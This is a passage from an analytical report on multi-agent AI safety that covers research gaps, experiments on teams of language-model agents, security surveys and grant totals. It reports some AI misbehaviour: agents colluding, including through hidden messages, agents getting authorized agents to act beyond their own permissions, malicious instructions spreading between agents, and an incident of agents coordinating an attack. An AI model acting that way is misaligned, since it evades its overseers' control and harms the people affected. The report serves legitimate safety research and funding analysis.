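| About 8 billion parameters | Single-agent | 23% | 64% |
| About 8 billion parameters | Understanding others | 44% | 55% |
| About 72 billion parameters | Single-agent | 42% | 71% |
| About 72 billion parameters | Understanding others | 57% | 67% |

The models started with higher scores on understanding others, which left less room to improve, but progress was slower even allowing for this. The smaller models closed 53% of the gap to a perfect score on the single-agent tests and only 20% on the others. On joint planning, models with about 8 billion parameters kept scoring between 20% and 35% in both families, up to Qwen2.5 and LLaMA 3.1.

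These results are weaker evidence about the agents that companies sell now, because all 41 models are open-weight and well behind the current leaders. The tests also consist of written questions, and a model that gives good answers about a coordination game may still play it badly, or the reverse. Hu and colleagues make the more lasting point that standard training methods reward a model for a fixed right answer, but the right move in a negotiation depends on who the partner is and what the partner has learned.

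Another limit of the older theory is that players in its standard models always try to maximise their payoff. Language models sometimes do not, as the idle agents in the experiment by Paliskara and colleagues show.

Other older tools should work for language-model agents with little change. *Agentifying Agentic AI* (Dignum and Dignum, 2025) describes a person who wants to avoid a visitor and asks her agent to find out when he arrives. Her agent asks the host's agent, which doesn't know, so the host's agent asks the visitor and tells him who wants to know. Agent languages from the 1990s had separate message types for "tell me if you know" and "find out for me". Language-model agents could use the same distinction, which would avoid this leak of private information.

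Methods from social science may work even better on AI agents than on people. Thomas Schelling used a model to show that mild preferences about neighbours can produce strongly segregated cities. Pierucci and colleagues want to explain group failures among AI agents similarly, by finding simple rules of interaction that are enough to produce them. Researchers can't change what a city's residents remember or the order in which they act, but whoever runs a group of AI agents can change both, test which change stops the failure, and then build it into the real system.

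The usefulness of older research also depends on its type. Wang, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Systems*, compare classical systems with those built on large models and find that collaboration has moved from exchanging low-level data to reasoning about meaning. Proofs that a group of drones will agree on a heading may therefore be of little use for language-model agents that negotiate a contract. Research on auctions, voting and reputation seems more useful, because its results depend mainly on what the participants want and know.

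### Neglect of a problem or of a literature

Researchers in multi-agent systems complain that people who build language-model agents ignore decades of relevant work. La Malfa and colleagues, including Michael Wooldridge of Oxford, who wrote a standard textbook on multi-agent systems, made this complaint in a position paper at NeurIPS 2025. They argue that many so-called multi-agent systems are closer to one program that passes text between language models in a set order. The agents rarely act at the same time, so their designers don't have to handle problems such as new data reaching an agent before it has finished with the last batch. These problems will sometimes arise in real deployments, and multi-agent systems research has had standard fixes for them since the 1990s.

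To support this, La Malfa and colleagues classified the test environments in about 110 papers from 2023 to 2025. Most environments responded predictably to the agents' actions, and the vast majority represented the world as text. They also cite a survey that attributed 37% of failures in teams of language models to poor coordination or agents working at cross purposes. This evidence shows that the newer research uses a narrow range of settings and that coordination is a weakness. It doesn't measure how often the newer papers cite the older field, which would more directly test whether they ignore it.

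Two other groups agree. Bădică and colleagues warn that rapid growth may lead people to abandon established principles, but they quote La Malfa and colleagues in support, so this is not an independent finding. Dignum and Dignum list ten ideas from their field and judge that current AI agents lack six of them, including negotiation, reputation and social norms, and use the other four only in a weak form. That may be a fair description of commercial products, but it seems too harsh for research. The first 50 papers in the October 2025 listing include a training environment for negotiating agents and a study of how groups of language models form norms.

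These researchers also have a stake, since they benefit if others read and cite their work. But Dignum and Dignum put part of the blame on their own community, which they say "has failed to communicate and leverage their own work".

Most of the complaint is about wasted effort and poor engineering, not danger. Dignum and Dignum connect it most closely to safety. They argue that many risks come from agents acting together, or pursuing conflicting aims, without any way to build trust or oversee the group.

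Some of these problems persist because developers neglect existing research, while others need new work even though a large literature exists. If a developer's agents leak a visitor's plans because nobody on the team had heard of message types, the team only needs to read about a known solution. A funder could help cheaply by paying for reviews, joint workshops or a few people who know both fields. Economists also understand collusion between pricing agents well, but competition law in most countries targets agreements between firms, and two algorithms can keep prices high without one. Nor does the older literature explain how to build a language model that reciprocates without learning to extort.

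The gap between the two fields may already be closing. AAMAS held a panel on cooperative AI in 2025 and added its area for generative and agentic AI a year later. About 34 of that area's 191 submissions became full papers. That is three-quarters of the number of multi-agent safety papers in the conference count, which covered seven and a half years, although many of the 34 presumably have nothing to do with safety.

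## Work on agent security and on language-model agents

Economists and game theorists mostly study what happens when each agent pursues its own interests, while security researchers also consider someone who wants the system to fail. Their papers on language-model agents have multiplied since 2023, and many of them study several agents. Security is therefore another field where multi-agent safety work may appear under a different name.

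### The claim that the work is scattered

In *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security*, Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues (2025) call the study of these problems "both neglected and scattered across disciplines". They find parts of this work in seven fields, including game theory, distributed computing and the security of AI models. The paper first appeared in May 2025, and they repeat the claim in a later version that cites work from 2026.

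Some of the relevant methods are old and well developed. Since the 1980s, cryptographers have had methods that let several parties compute a result together without showing one another their data. By 2008, Los Angeles International Airport was using a game-theoretic model in which the defender acts partly at random so that an attacker cannot predict the defender's actions. But researchers in these fields did not design their methods for agents that negotiate in ordinary language. AI security researchers do study language models, though according to Schroeder de Witt and colleagues, they have mostly looked at attacks on a single model.

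Their central argument is that secure agents can form an insecure system. Suppose an agent accepts 5% of the malicious instructions it receives from other agents and forwards each one it accepts to all its contacts. If every agent has 10 contacts, each agent that accepts an instruction leads 0.5 others to accept it on average, and the instruction usually dies out after about two agents have accepted it (1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2). If every agent has 30 contacts, the average rises to 1.5, and the instruction can spread to more than half of a large network. The agents are identical in both cases, so testing one alone would give 5% either way. An honest mistake, such as a wrong figure in shared notes, can spread the same way.

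The other threats also depend on relations between agents. Three agents' approvals of a payment are not independent if the agents are secretly coordinating. An agent that lacks permission to do something may get an authorized agent to do it. Two facts that are harmless separately may reveal a secret when combined. Because many companies let agents use the login of a person or an existing service, the records may not show which agent did what.

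Older results often need new assumptions before they apply to language-model agents. Under a classic guarantee in distributed computing, a group can reach agreement if fewer than a third of its members are faulty or malicious, so a group of seven can tolerate two. But if five of the seven run on the same language model, one flaw in that model could make all five fail together. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) make the related point in *SoK*, a review of multi-agent security research, that agents sharing a model, a prompt or a source may agree without providing independent evidence.

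All this supports "scattered" better than "neglected". Whether the area is neglected depends on how much each field has already done, and on how the area is defined. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues include the people who run the agents and the suppliers of models and code, so their definition of multi-agent security can cover a phishing email to a developer. It therefore includes a good part of ordinary cybersecurity, which is not neglected. They also deliberately include threats that few people have yet observed, and it is hard to say whether such threats get enough attention for their size.

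### How much agent security is about interaction

Three surveys give numbers, each using different criteria to select or sort papers. Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Agentic Security*, sorted papers by whether the system had one agent or several. For attacks, they also recorded the channel through which the attack arrived. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, sorted papers into seven layers of the system, from the underlying model up to governance. Yang and colleagues included only work in which at least two agents can affect each other's output, and excluded systems where a single agent plans and checks its own work.

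| Survey | What counts as interaction | Papers on interaction | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shahriar and colleagues, all papers | The system has several agents | 58 | 274 | 21% |
| Shahriar and colleagues, attacks with a known channel | The attack arrives in a message from another agent | 5 | 74 | 7% |
| Chu, attacks on the six technical layers | The attack targets coordination between agents, or the wider ecosystem of tools and suppliers | 26 | 64 | 41% |
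| Yang and colleagues | Two or more agents affect each other's output | 197 | none given | unknown |

The 7% is too low for this purpose, because an attack can arrive in a document and then spread between agents. The 21% is probably too high, because it includes papers about teams of agents that do security work, such as looking for weaknesses in a network, and these papers may not cover harm from interaction between agents.

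Chu's 41% is higher still, for two reasons. The ecosystem layer includes attacks through faulty or malicious tools, which can harm an agent that never interacts with another agent. Chu also included 26 recent preprints with few citations because they covered topics with little existing research, which raises the share of those topics. A fair guess is that between 10% and 20% of agent-security papers are about interaction, and that most of the rest are about one agent and its users, documents and tools. That would still be far more than multi-agent safety's 1.9% share in the conference count.

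General surveys can miss much of this literature. Shahriar and colleagues found 25 papers devoted to testing agents' weaknesses, but none of them tested messages between agents. Yang and colleagues, who searched specifically for multi-agent work, found 44 works that evaluate its security. Their full collection has 197 works, more than four times the 45 safety papers from the three machine-learning conferences. Some of the difference comes from lower standards for inclusion, since 82 of the 197 had neither passed peer review nor received ten citations. The other 115 still show that multi-agent security research is not tiny in absolute terms.

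However, many of these works cannot show that interaction caused the failure they report. A team of agents may leak private data because its members pass it around, or because any one of them would have leaked it alone. Of the 44 evaluations, 21 tested a failure that a single agent could also show, but only six of those ran a single agent for comparison. Thirty-six tested something with no single-agent equivalent, such as collusion (some tested both kinds). Only 12 of those 36 changed the relation they studied, for example by cutting a line of communication, to see what difference it made. So at most 18 of the 44 isolated the effect of interaction.

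### Experiments that isolate interaction

Srinivasan and colleagues compared teams with single agents throughout, usually with about 30 runs for each model and arrangement. In their sepsis task, treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, but a program that kept the average cost within the $1,000 target could treat only 14 patients, so it would miss at least half the cases.

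To find out why teams chose worse programs, the researchers had a language model read the agents' transcripts and record whether anyone tested the finished program, noticed harm to patients, and tried to fix it. Across models, single agents detected 24.1 percentage points more sepsis cases than teams. The gap fell to 18.4 points after accounting for testing, to 16.8 after adding whether anyone noticed harm, and to 3.9 after adding whether anyone tried to fix it. The last drop was the largest, which suggests that teams did worse mainly because they failed to act on known problems, although the size of each drop may depend on the order in which the researchers added the factors.

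The model that read the transcripts knew how each run had ended, so it may have been quicker to see neglect in the bad ones, even though it had to quote evidence. The researchers' tests of changes to the teams are more convincing than this analysis. Asking agents to review one another's modules did not reliably help, and neither did a group chat. Making one agent responsible for the safety of the whole program worked better, though not for every model.

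Diffusion of responsibility explained less in another task, where the agents built a program to recommend 50 of 90 news articles. Half of the 90 were misinformation, so at least five of any 50 recommended articles, or 10%, had to be misinformation, while the safety goal allowed only 5%. Teams did between 3 and 17 points worse than single agents, but the three behaviours consistently accounted for part of the gap on only one of the five models. Diffusion of responsibility seems to be one of several causes of unsafe teams.

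In the sepsis and news tasks, all the agents worked for the same principal. Paliskara and colleagues instead gave each user a separate agent. They tested 77 scenarios across four settings: the shared computing budget, merging code changes before a release, finding urgent appointments at a fully booked clinic, and arranging group meals and trips. They usually ran each scenario 20 times per arrangement.

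The table compares one agent that served everybody with separate agents that could message each other. The first two rows show the value achieved as a share of the best possible value. The clinic row shows how often an urgent patient got an appointment in time and the patient whose slot they took got a new one.

| Setting | Opus 5, one agent | Opus 5, separate agents | Sonnet 5, one agent | Sonnet 5, separate agents |
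|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Code changes | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic | 84.3% | 70.5% | 74.2% | 65.3% |

When one user made a special request for a group meal or trip, such as eating early because of medication, a single agent honoured it about twice as often as separate agents did.

Much of this came from poor procedure rather than conflict. In the meal and trip scenarios, the agent that placed the order had been sent the request in 94–99% of cases, but had it in view when ordering in only 47–67%. The researchers reran failed cases with a rule that stopped an agent from ordering while it had unread messages. Opus 5 agents honoured the request in 73% of these reruns, compared with 46% of reruns without the rule. In the clinic scenario, stricter booking instructions raised the score of separate Opus 5 agents from 70.5% to 95.3%, which was higher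 than the single agent's score without those instructions.

Letting agents send messages did not always help either. Messages raised scores on the computing budget task, but at the clinic Opus 5 agents scored higher without them (81.0%) than with them (69.5%), perhaps because they could still read shared notes about patients. A rule such as "let agents communicate" is therefore too crude for a safety standard.

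Paliskara and colleagues suspect that no agent took responsibility for deciding which jobs mattered most on the shared budget, much as no agent in the sepsis teams looked after the whole program. If they are right, some lessons from single-principal teams will carry over to agents with different principals, but who can apply them will differ. A company can appoint a lead for its own agents, and the owner of a booking platform can block orders while messages are unread, but agents that meet without a common platform have nobody to do either.

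A third experiment shows especially clearly why tests of one agent are not enough. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), nine agents shared a record of past results and could complete up to eight jobs. In one condition, all nine agents in a group saw the same arbitrary number in their instructions. In another, each saw a different number. Both conditions used the same 24 numbers equally often, so the complete set of instructions was identical and only its distribution among the groups changed.

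With OpenAI's Sol, groups completed an average of 7.25 jobs when each agent was given a different number and 5.12 when all were given the same one. With Google's Gemini, the averages were 7.25 and 5.50. The agents chose the main option about equally often in both conditions (158 and 160 times out of 216 for Sol), so the difference came from which agents made the same choice together. Copies of one model tend to respond alike to the same instructions, and giving each a different number breaks the pattern. Testing every set of instructions on a single agent would show no difference between the conditions. Giving agents different numbers is easy, but it did not work for Anthropic's Haiku, which made the same choice in every condition.

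### Are settings with several principals the real gap?

Some recent surveys sort systems by who controls the agents. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, distinguishes systems that one organisation governs, systems in which several organisations accept common rules, and open environments with no central authority. *Toward a Safe Internet of Agents* (2025) separates single agents, closed multi-agent systems and open ones. Together with Paliskara and colleagues' review of earlier work, these divisions give a rough map of the experiments on language-model agents.

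| Setting | Examples | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| One principal, several agents | Shen and colleagues; Srinivasan and colleagues | Most evaluations of teams |
| Several principals, one shared agent | The single agents in the study by Paliskara and colleagues | Most work on systems with several users |
| Several principals in an abstract game | GovSim; the public goods game | A growing number of studies |
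| Several principals, each with an agent, in a practical task | The separate agents in the study by Paliskara and colleagues | A few studies, including one on markets and one on calendars |
| Agents of independent principals that can join or leave | None among the 44 evaluations that Yang and colleagues examined | Almost nothing |

The last row shows the clearest gap. In 42 of the 44 evaluations, the same agents took part throughout. In the other two, agents could create new agents, but one administrator controlled them all. These tests provide little evidence about how a system should admit an unfamiliar company's agent, decide how much to trust it, or remove its influence after it leaves.

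Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *Seven Security Challenges in Cross-domain Multi-agent LLM Systems*, reached a similar view from a list of seven problems that arise or get worse when agents belong to different organisations. They found no earlier evidence on five of the problems and partial evidence on the other two. One of the five is conflicting incentives. In their example, a hospital's diagnostic agent works with a drug company's agent, which recommends treatments and gains when the hospital prescribes the company's drugs. Economists have studied advisers with conflicts of interest for decades, and auction theory and research on pricing algorithms normally deal with competing principals, so the missing evidence must be about language-model agents.

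The gap is therefore more in practical experiments than in theory. One possible reason is that such systems are still uncommon, as the sponsors of the 2026 funding call conceded. But Paliskara and colleagues point out that several people's agents can already add items to a shared DoorDash food order.

Cost is another reason. Running every arrangement once in the 74 scenarios that Paliskara and colleagues plan to release takes about 5.4 billion tokens (the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes) and about 370 hours if the runs happen one after another. Both their study and the one by Srinivasan and colleagues came out of Anthropic's fellowship programme. A university group with good ideas for such experiments might be unable to pay for them, so grants for computing could do more here than in fields where the main expense is salaries.

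Single-principal teams still need work. Srinivasan and colleagues tested their remedies only on Claude models, and better models alone may not close the gap between teams and single agents. But the company that runs an unsafe team can change it, whereas Reid and colleagues find that a deploying organisation can do less to control its agents as they move from internal systems to shared and then open ones. Given the experimental evidence, the funders' preference for multi-principal systems looks sensible, particularly for work on agents that do not know each other.

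### Papers that claim to be the first

In *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (December 2025), Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov describe their study as "the first to closely investigate" systemic risks from interacting AI, meaning risks whose consequences could affect a large part of society. They built two scenarios, one about electricity grids and one about social welfare, and used them to classify these risks.

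Darius and colleagues make the claim much narrower in their own review of earlier work. They say that existing studies do not cover all three of AI, systemic risk and interaction, but acknowledge a "significant overlap" with the survey by Hammond and colleagues, published ten months earlier. Their grid scenario includes trading agents that all move in the same direction and agents that keep energy prices high without an agreement. Hammond and colleagues had already covered feedback loops and collusion, and Calvano and colleagues had demonstrated the pricing problem in 2020. They also cite David Manheim, who in 2019 described ways that multi-agent systems can fail.

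So the study was not the first on its subject in any broad sense, though it made some additions, including a way to diagram interacting systems and a category of "agent exit risks". A funder who read only the summary might think the whole subject was new in December 2025, but at least four earlier works on neighbouring questions appear two pages later.

Other claims of this kind also depend on a narrow description. Shahriar and colleagues call theirs the first "holistic" survey of agent security, but they compare it with eight earlier surveys. Their main addition is a full treatment of how people use agents for security work. *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) claims to be the first review in its field to comply with PRISMA 2020, a standard for reporting how researchers search for and select studies. Chu had published a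 review inspired by PRISMA four months earlier, though only one person sorted the papers. The later review's claim may well be true, but it concerns the review's method and does not mean the subject lacked reviews.

Schroeder de Witt and colleagues likewise "introduce" multi-agent security as a new field, though they note that a 2023 NeurIPS workshop had introduced it. They also cite a 2015 framework for the security of older multi-agent systems, which they consider too limited for agents that communicate freely.

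Researchers who make such claims usually cite the closest earlier work. Ko et al., Darius et al., Schroeder de Witt et al. and Yang et al. all discuss the survey by Hammond et al. This common point of reference makes the newer literature less scattered than the number of claimed "firsts" suggests. Its links to older fields are weaker, as the complaints from multi-agent systems researchers also indicate.

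Researchers from new disciplines are still entering the field. Campedelli (2025), in *A Criminology of Machines*, argues that criminologists have treated AI mainly as a tool, for research or for crime, and should start to study how AI agents behave towards one another. One question is whether theories of human crime would explain unlawful behaviour that emerges among machines. Campedelli draws on Hammond and colleagues and on Schroeder de Witt, so this work is connected to AI safety from the start. But a search of computer science papers could easily miss the article.

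The field has many reviews but far fewer shared measurements. Yang and colleagues compare their review with 13 earlier ones, about one for every 15 works in their collection. Of the 124 tests and datasets that Shahriar and colleagues counted in papers on threats to agents, 93 were used in only one paper each. Thirteen of the evaluations that Yang and colleagues examined calculated an "attack success rate", but they did not all count the same thing. A rate of 60% might refer to messages in one paper and to whole runs in another, so readers cannot tell from the published figures which system was safer.

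## Grant totals

Grants show what work funders want done next. Between 2021 and mid-2026, funders publicly set aside about $14m in grants for research on multi-agent safety and cooperative AI. A broader count, which includes a British government programme on secure AI agents, comes to about $90m. That is still less than the unconditional part of a single grant made to an alignment organisation in 2026.

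Both totals, like the paper counts, depend on labels, so they leave out money that reaches the subject through general AI safety funds or university budgets. In the figures below, other currencies are converted to dollars at round rates of £1 to $1.30, €1 to $1.10 and 10 Swedish kronor to $1.

### The Cooperative AI Foundation's grants

The Cooperative AI Foundation (2024) published the amounts of 12 research grants on a page last updated on 19 December 2024. It added five grants on another page, updated on 22 July 2025, and noted that it had made four more in 2025 that it had not yet published (Cooperative AI Foundation, 2025). The 17 published grants total about $3.7m. The two largest, $500,000 each, went to a Carnegie Mellon University laboratory that works on game theory for cooperating machines and to a Stanford project on how people judge whether one agent is helping or hindering another.

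The table sorts these grants by the year each project began. The last column comes from the Cooperative AI Foundation's audited accounts, *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 31 December 2023* (2023) and *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 31 December 2024* (2024).

| Year | Published grants that began | Published sum | Grants in the accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
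| 2021 | 2 | $0.72m | – |
| 2022 | 0 | 0 | $0.02m |
| 2023 | 5 | $0.91m | $2.36m |
| 2024 | 7 | $1.88m | $1.34m |
| 2025 (to July) | 3 | $0.20m | – |

The columns differ mainly because of timing. The accounts normally record a grant in the year the Foundation offers it or, if the grant has conditions, the year the recipient meets them. They therefore seem to count Stanford's $500,000 and two Harvard grants worth $373,264 in 2023, although the projects began in 2024. The difference for Cornell is harder to explain. The accounts list £194,277, about twice the $123,682 on the published list, possibly because the published list shows only part of the grant.

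The accounts also include PhD fellowships and small grants, which made up a third of the 2024 total. The *Financial history* on the Charity Commission's website has a lower figure for that year because it includes only grants to institutions, omitting £278,142 in fellowships. The Foundation's 2024 grant total is therefore $1.88m, $1.34m or $0.98m, depending on the source.

Some of this money falls outside multi-agent safety. One Harvard project aims to make an AI system serve a whole group of people, and another aims to help human negotiators in humanitarian crises. Both are cooperative AI, but neither is mainly about harm between AI agents. Removing them would cut the $3.7m by 12%. Also removing the Stanford project, a borderline case, would bring the cut to about a quarter.

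### One donor and three figures

Nearly all the Cooperative AI Foundation's income comes from Macroscopic Ventures, a Swiss non-profit formerly called Polaris Ventures. The Foundation describes this backing on its website as a $15m commitment. It reported a four-year commitment of £8.95m from Polaris in its 2023 accounts, and a four-year commitment of $11.4m from Macroscopic in its 2024 accounts.

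The figures in the accounts almost certainly describe the same commitment, because £8.95m was worth about $11.4m at the end of 2023. The accounts don't show how that commitment relates to the $15m. Counting the three figures as separate gifts would wrongly give a total of about $38m.

An estimate based on the Foundation's founding pledge would also greatly overstate what researchers had received by 2024. From 2022 to 2024 the Foundation's income was £6.76m, or about $8.8m, and it recorded £2.85m of grants in its accounts. Most of the rest went into reserves, staff, and events such as summer schools.

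The field's funding is also fragile because it depends on one donor. Clifton, whose 2020 agenda was an early argument for this research, now makes grants at Macroscopic and is a trustee of the Foundation. Such overlap between advocates and funders is common in small fields, but the Foundation's budget is therefore not independent evidence that outsiders accept the case for more work.

### The 2026 fund

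The joint fund that opened on 11 June 2026 is worth up to $10m, nearly three times the total of the 17 published grants. Projects can last one or two years. Applicants can ask for up to $300,000 in the lower tier, or between $300,000 and $1m in the upper one.

A $10m fund would pay for ten projects at $1m each, or for 33 at the lower tier's ceiling of $300,000, with $100,000 left over. A mixture of five at $1m and 16 at $300,000 would cost $9.8m. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Research Grants 2025* (2025) puts the Foundation's median grant near £150,000. At that size, the fund could support about 51 projects.

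Five organisations back the fund: Google DeepMind, Schmidt Sciences, the Cooperative AI Foundation, ARIA and Google.org. Each can list it among its own programmes, so anyone who adds up funders' programmes might count it five times, as $50m. The announcements don't give each organisation's share.

The full headline amount is not guaranteed, because Schmidt Sciences, which manages the call, pays for long projects through a series of one-year gifts. According to the Foundation's version of the call, later years are "not assured", so a team with a two-year award of $1m might receive only the first year's money. Schmidt can pay in advance if a university must have several years of salary secured before it hires somebody. Overheads can take at most 10% of any project Schmidt funds, which leaves at least $270,000 of a $300,000 award for the research itself.

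Companies can join a project but cannot lead one. Reviewers also consider whether a failure of markets, incentives or coordination makes companies unlikely to solve the problem. That criterion makes it harder to get funding for research on single-principal teams. In its own grants, the Foundation also gives less weight to settings in which all the agents share a goal. Researchers who want to repeat the experiments by Srinivasan and colleagues may have to find other funding.

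O'Brien and colleagues asked specialists whether an extra $10m over two years would bring significant progress in a given area. The 2026 fund comes close to testing this, but it covers most of the six multi-agent areas at once. An equal split among all six would give each less than $1.7m.

The funders planned to announce the winners in autumn 2026. By 9 September, a month after the deadline, the Cooperative AI Foundation had not listed them on its blog. The $10m is a maximum, so the awards could total less.

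### A larger programme with a wider purpose

The largest sum, nearly £50m, comes from ARIA, a British government research agency. The money is for *Scaling Trust*, a programme on letting AI agents coordinate securely on people's behalf. The programme centres on an "Arena", a physical space where agents will run businesses in a small economy, make payments and operate machines. Teams will compete there for a prize pool of several million pounds.

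ARIA's *Scaling Trust call for proposals* (2026) offered grants of £100,000 to £3m for projects of three to 18 months. ARIA planned to support four to six teams building tools, such as agents that can negotiate securely. It also planned to support three research centres and four to 12 other teams doing fundamental research. The total is 11 to 21 recipients, not counting the Arena.

Much of this clearly concerns multi-agent security, since ARIA wants agents to remain secure when other agents are hostile. But the programme also includes work with little connection to harm between agents. The early projects ARIA funded include one on formally verified coordination, but also one on supply-chain data and one on "trusted molecular memory". In its *Scaling Trust FAQs Webinar 1* (2026), ARIA told applicants that using AI agents to monitor buildings and bridges could qualify for one track.

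If half the programme were relevant, it would add about $32m, more than three times the 2026 fund. The one-half share is an assumption. A better estimate would require a list of ARIA's awards, with the amount for each project, and someone to judge which projects concern interaction between agents.

Other funders publish even less. The Foresight Institute has a grant area for safe multi-agent systems but does not say how much its past projects there received. One of these projects concerns agents that collude through hidden messages, which is clearly multi-agent safety. Another concerns a single agent that must reason about its own place in the world, which could equally count as agent foundations. The Cooperative AI Foundation is a past recipient, so adding the two organisations' totals could count some money twice.

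Schmidt Sciences made 27 AI safety grants worth $10m in 2025 and may spend about $20m in 2026, according to the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a digest of private funders. These figures cover AI safety in general, and the 2026 figure may include Schmidt's share of the joint fund.

Macroscopic is the most important unknown among private funders. It plans to give away $100m in 2026, and cooperation between advanced AI systems is one of its three AI safety priorities. The $100m may also cover other causes, such as animal welfare, and nothing shows that Macroscopic divides its money equally among its priorities. If it split the full $100m equally among the three AI safety priorities, about $33m would go to cooperation in one year, more than twice the $14m total.

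### A narrow total and a broad one

The narrow total includes only grants whose funder named multi-agent safety or cooperative AI as the subject. The broad total includes all the money funders have pledged to the subject, including all of Scaling Trust.

| Money | Published sum | Date | Narrow | Broad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Foundation's 17 research grants | $3.7m after conversion | 2021 to July 2025 | $3.7m | part of founding gift |
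| The Foundation's fellowships and small grants | £349,420 | 2024 only | $0.5m | part of founding gift |
| Founding gift to the Foundation | $15m | pledge, as described in 2025 | – | $15m |
| Joint fund | up to $10m | June 2026 | $10m | $10m |
| Scaling Trust | nearly £50m | 2026 | – | $65m |
| Foresight Institute's multi-agent grants | none | – | unknown | unknown |
| **Total** | | | **$14m** | **$90m** |

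The founding gift pays for the Cooperative AI Foundation's grants, so a total that includes both counts the same money twice. In 2024 the Foundation gave £54,544 to MATS Research, which trains AI safety researchers. Adding up what Macroscopic, the Foundation and MATS each spent would count that money three times.

The narrow total assumes that the funders award the full $10m. It omits the four unpublished grants from 2025, which would add about $0.8m if each were the Foundation's median size. It also omits any later grants and the fellowships from other years. Together, these omissions probably amount to a few million dollars at most. If researchers spend the last of the money in 2028, the narrow total will average less than $2m a year over eight years.

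The broad total is much less reliable. It assumes that the Foundation eventually spends the whole $15m on the field, including salaries and events, and that every Scaling Trust project is relevant. It also assumes that the joint fund is entirely new money, though the Foundation's share may come out of its founding gift and ARIA's out of Scaling Trust. If the joint fund's whole $10m came from money already in the table, the broad total would fall to $80m.

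### Public science grants

Neither total includes ordinary public grants for game theory, multi-agent reinforcement learning or computer security, and no reliable sum for them is available. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* leaves out all government money. To produce a total, somebody would need to search the grant databases of research councils in many countries and decide whether each project counts. They would also need a rule for dividing grants that only partly concern harm between agents.

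The number of papers allows a very rough guess at annual spending. Titles in the October 2025 listing of multi-agent preprints suggested between 100 and 400 relevant papers a year. If a grant of £150,000 produces three papers, each costs about $65,000, and the relevant papers would cost between $6.5m and $26m a year.

The figure of three papers per grant is invented, and public grants certainly don't pay for all of this research, because companies employ some of the researchers and the Foundation's grants pay others. But even the low estimate is more than three times the narrow total's annual average, so most research on interacting agents probably gets its money from budgets that no count of AI safety grants would include. This fits the view that the work is scattered, but it doesn't show that the research is the kind safety funders want.

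### Compared with other AI safety money

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is by far the largest private funder of AI safety. In *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), it reports committing $168m in 2024 and $351m in 2025 to technical AI safety, security and field-building, and expects to commit more than $1bn in 2026. In 2024, the Cooperative AI Foundation's grants were equal to 0.8% of Coefficient's.

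The rows of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* add up to about $550m from all the listed funders in 2025 and about $1.8bn expected in 2026. Many of the rows are best guesses, and some money appears twice because funders give to one another. The *Bulletin* also puts Coefficient's 2025 giving at $400m, which is $49m more than Coefficient's own figure, probably because it counts different programmes. On these numbers, the joint fund equals about 0.6% of private AI safety funding expected in 2026, while multi-agent safety made up 1.9% of safety papers in the conference count.

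The table sets the fund beside some of Coefficient's other commitments.

| Commitment | Sum | Period | Compared with the joint fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint multi-agent fund | up to $10m | projects of 1–2 years | 1 |
| Institute to draw top mathematicians into AI safety | $10m | initial grant | 1 |
| Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress | $68m | 3 years | 7 times |
| Redwood Research, known for work on control | more than $70m | 2 years | 7 times |
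| Resolution, unconditional part | $108m | not given | 11 times |
| Resolution, full grant | $160m | not given | 16 times |
| All Coefficient's AI safety commitments in August 2026 | $352m | 1 month | 35 times |

Resolution is a new organisation that does rigorous alignment research. According to its *Announcing our USD160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, it will receive the last $52m only if it hires successfully and needs the computing power. The fair comparison is therefore between the other $108m and the part of the joint fund that the funders actually award. Resolution will also give a small part of its money to other researchers. If some of them study interacting agents, their projects will belong to multi-agent safety even though the grant was for alignment.

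Totals that cover several years can also mislead. Epoch's $68m comes to about $23m a year, while Redwood's $70m comes to at least $35m a year. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reported a $36m grant to Redwood. This may be roughly one year of the same money, so adding it to the $70m would probably be a mistake.

Some funding totals also include money that may never be paid. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) includes pledges to match outside donations. A charity that attracts no donations receives nothing from such a pledge, even though a total may count it in full.

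Even after these adjustments, labelled multi-agent work receives a very small share of private AI safety money, which supports the claim of relative neglect better than the paper counts did. Control looked more neglected than multi-agent safety when measured by papers, but the order is reversed when measured by funding. Redwood alone will receive about five times the narrow multi-agent total, though it also works on subjects other than control.

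The comparison is still unfair to Coefficient, because some of its general grants support work on groups of agents. For example, Redwood's chief scientist helped investigate an incident in which OpenAI's agents coordinated an attack on another company. Coefficient's announcement does not break down its spending by research topic. If just 1% of its 2026 money went to multi-agent work, that would add at least $10m, matching the joint fund.

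Coefficient's calls for technical proposals could show whether it invited applications on interacting agents, but someone would have to classify its grants one by one to find out how much it spent on this work. The 0.6% figure covers only earmarked money, and the true share is probably higher.

### Whether money is the bottleneck

A small total can mean that funders ignored good researchers, or that they found few projects worth funding. The Foundation's experience in 2024 partly supports the second explanation. It had expected to commit up to £1.57m to new research if it received enough good proposals. It received just over 350 applications, funded three for a total of £657,000, and asked two other teams for revisions. At the end of the year it held £2.72m in reserves, enough for about a year and a half of spending at the 2024 rate.

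This doesn't prove that good researchers were scarce. The Foundation responded by describing its topics more precisely and asking for short outlines before full proposals, which suggests that many applicants had misunderstood what it wanted. Its standards may also have been too strict. Even so, doubling the Foundation's budget in 2024 would probably not have doubled its research grants.

Coefficient also says that, across AI safety, its own staff time is the main limit on its work and there are more promising projects than people to do them. Resolution offers pay well above the norm at universities and non-profits. A game theorist who could work on either multi-agent safety or Resolution's subject might earn much more at Resolution than on a university grant, so the growth of other safety areas could make multi-agent researchers harder to find.

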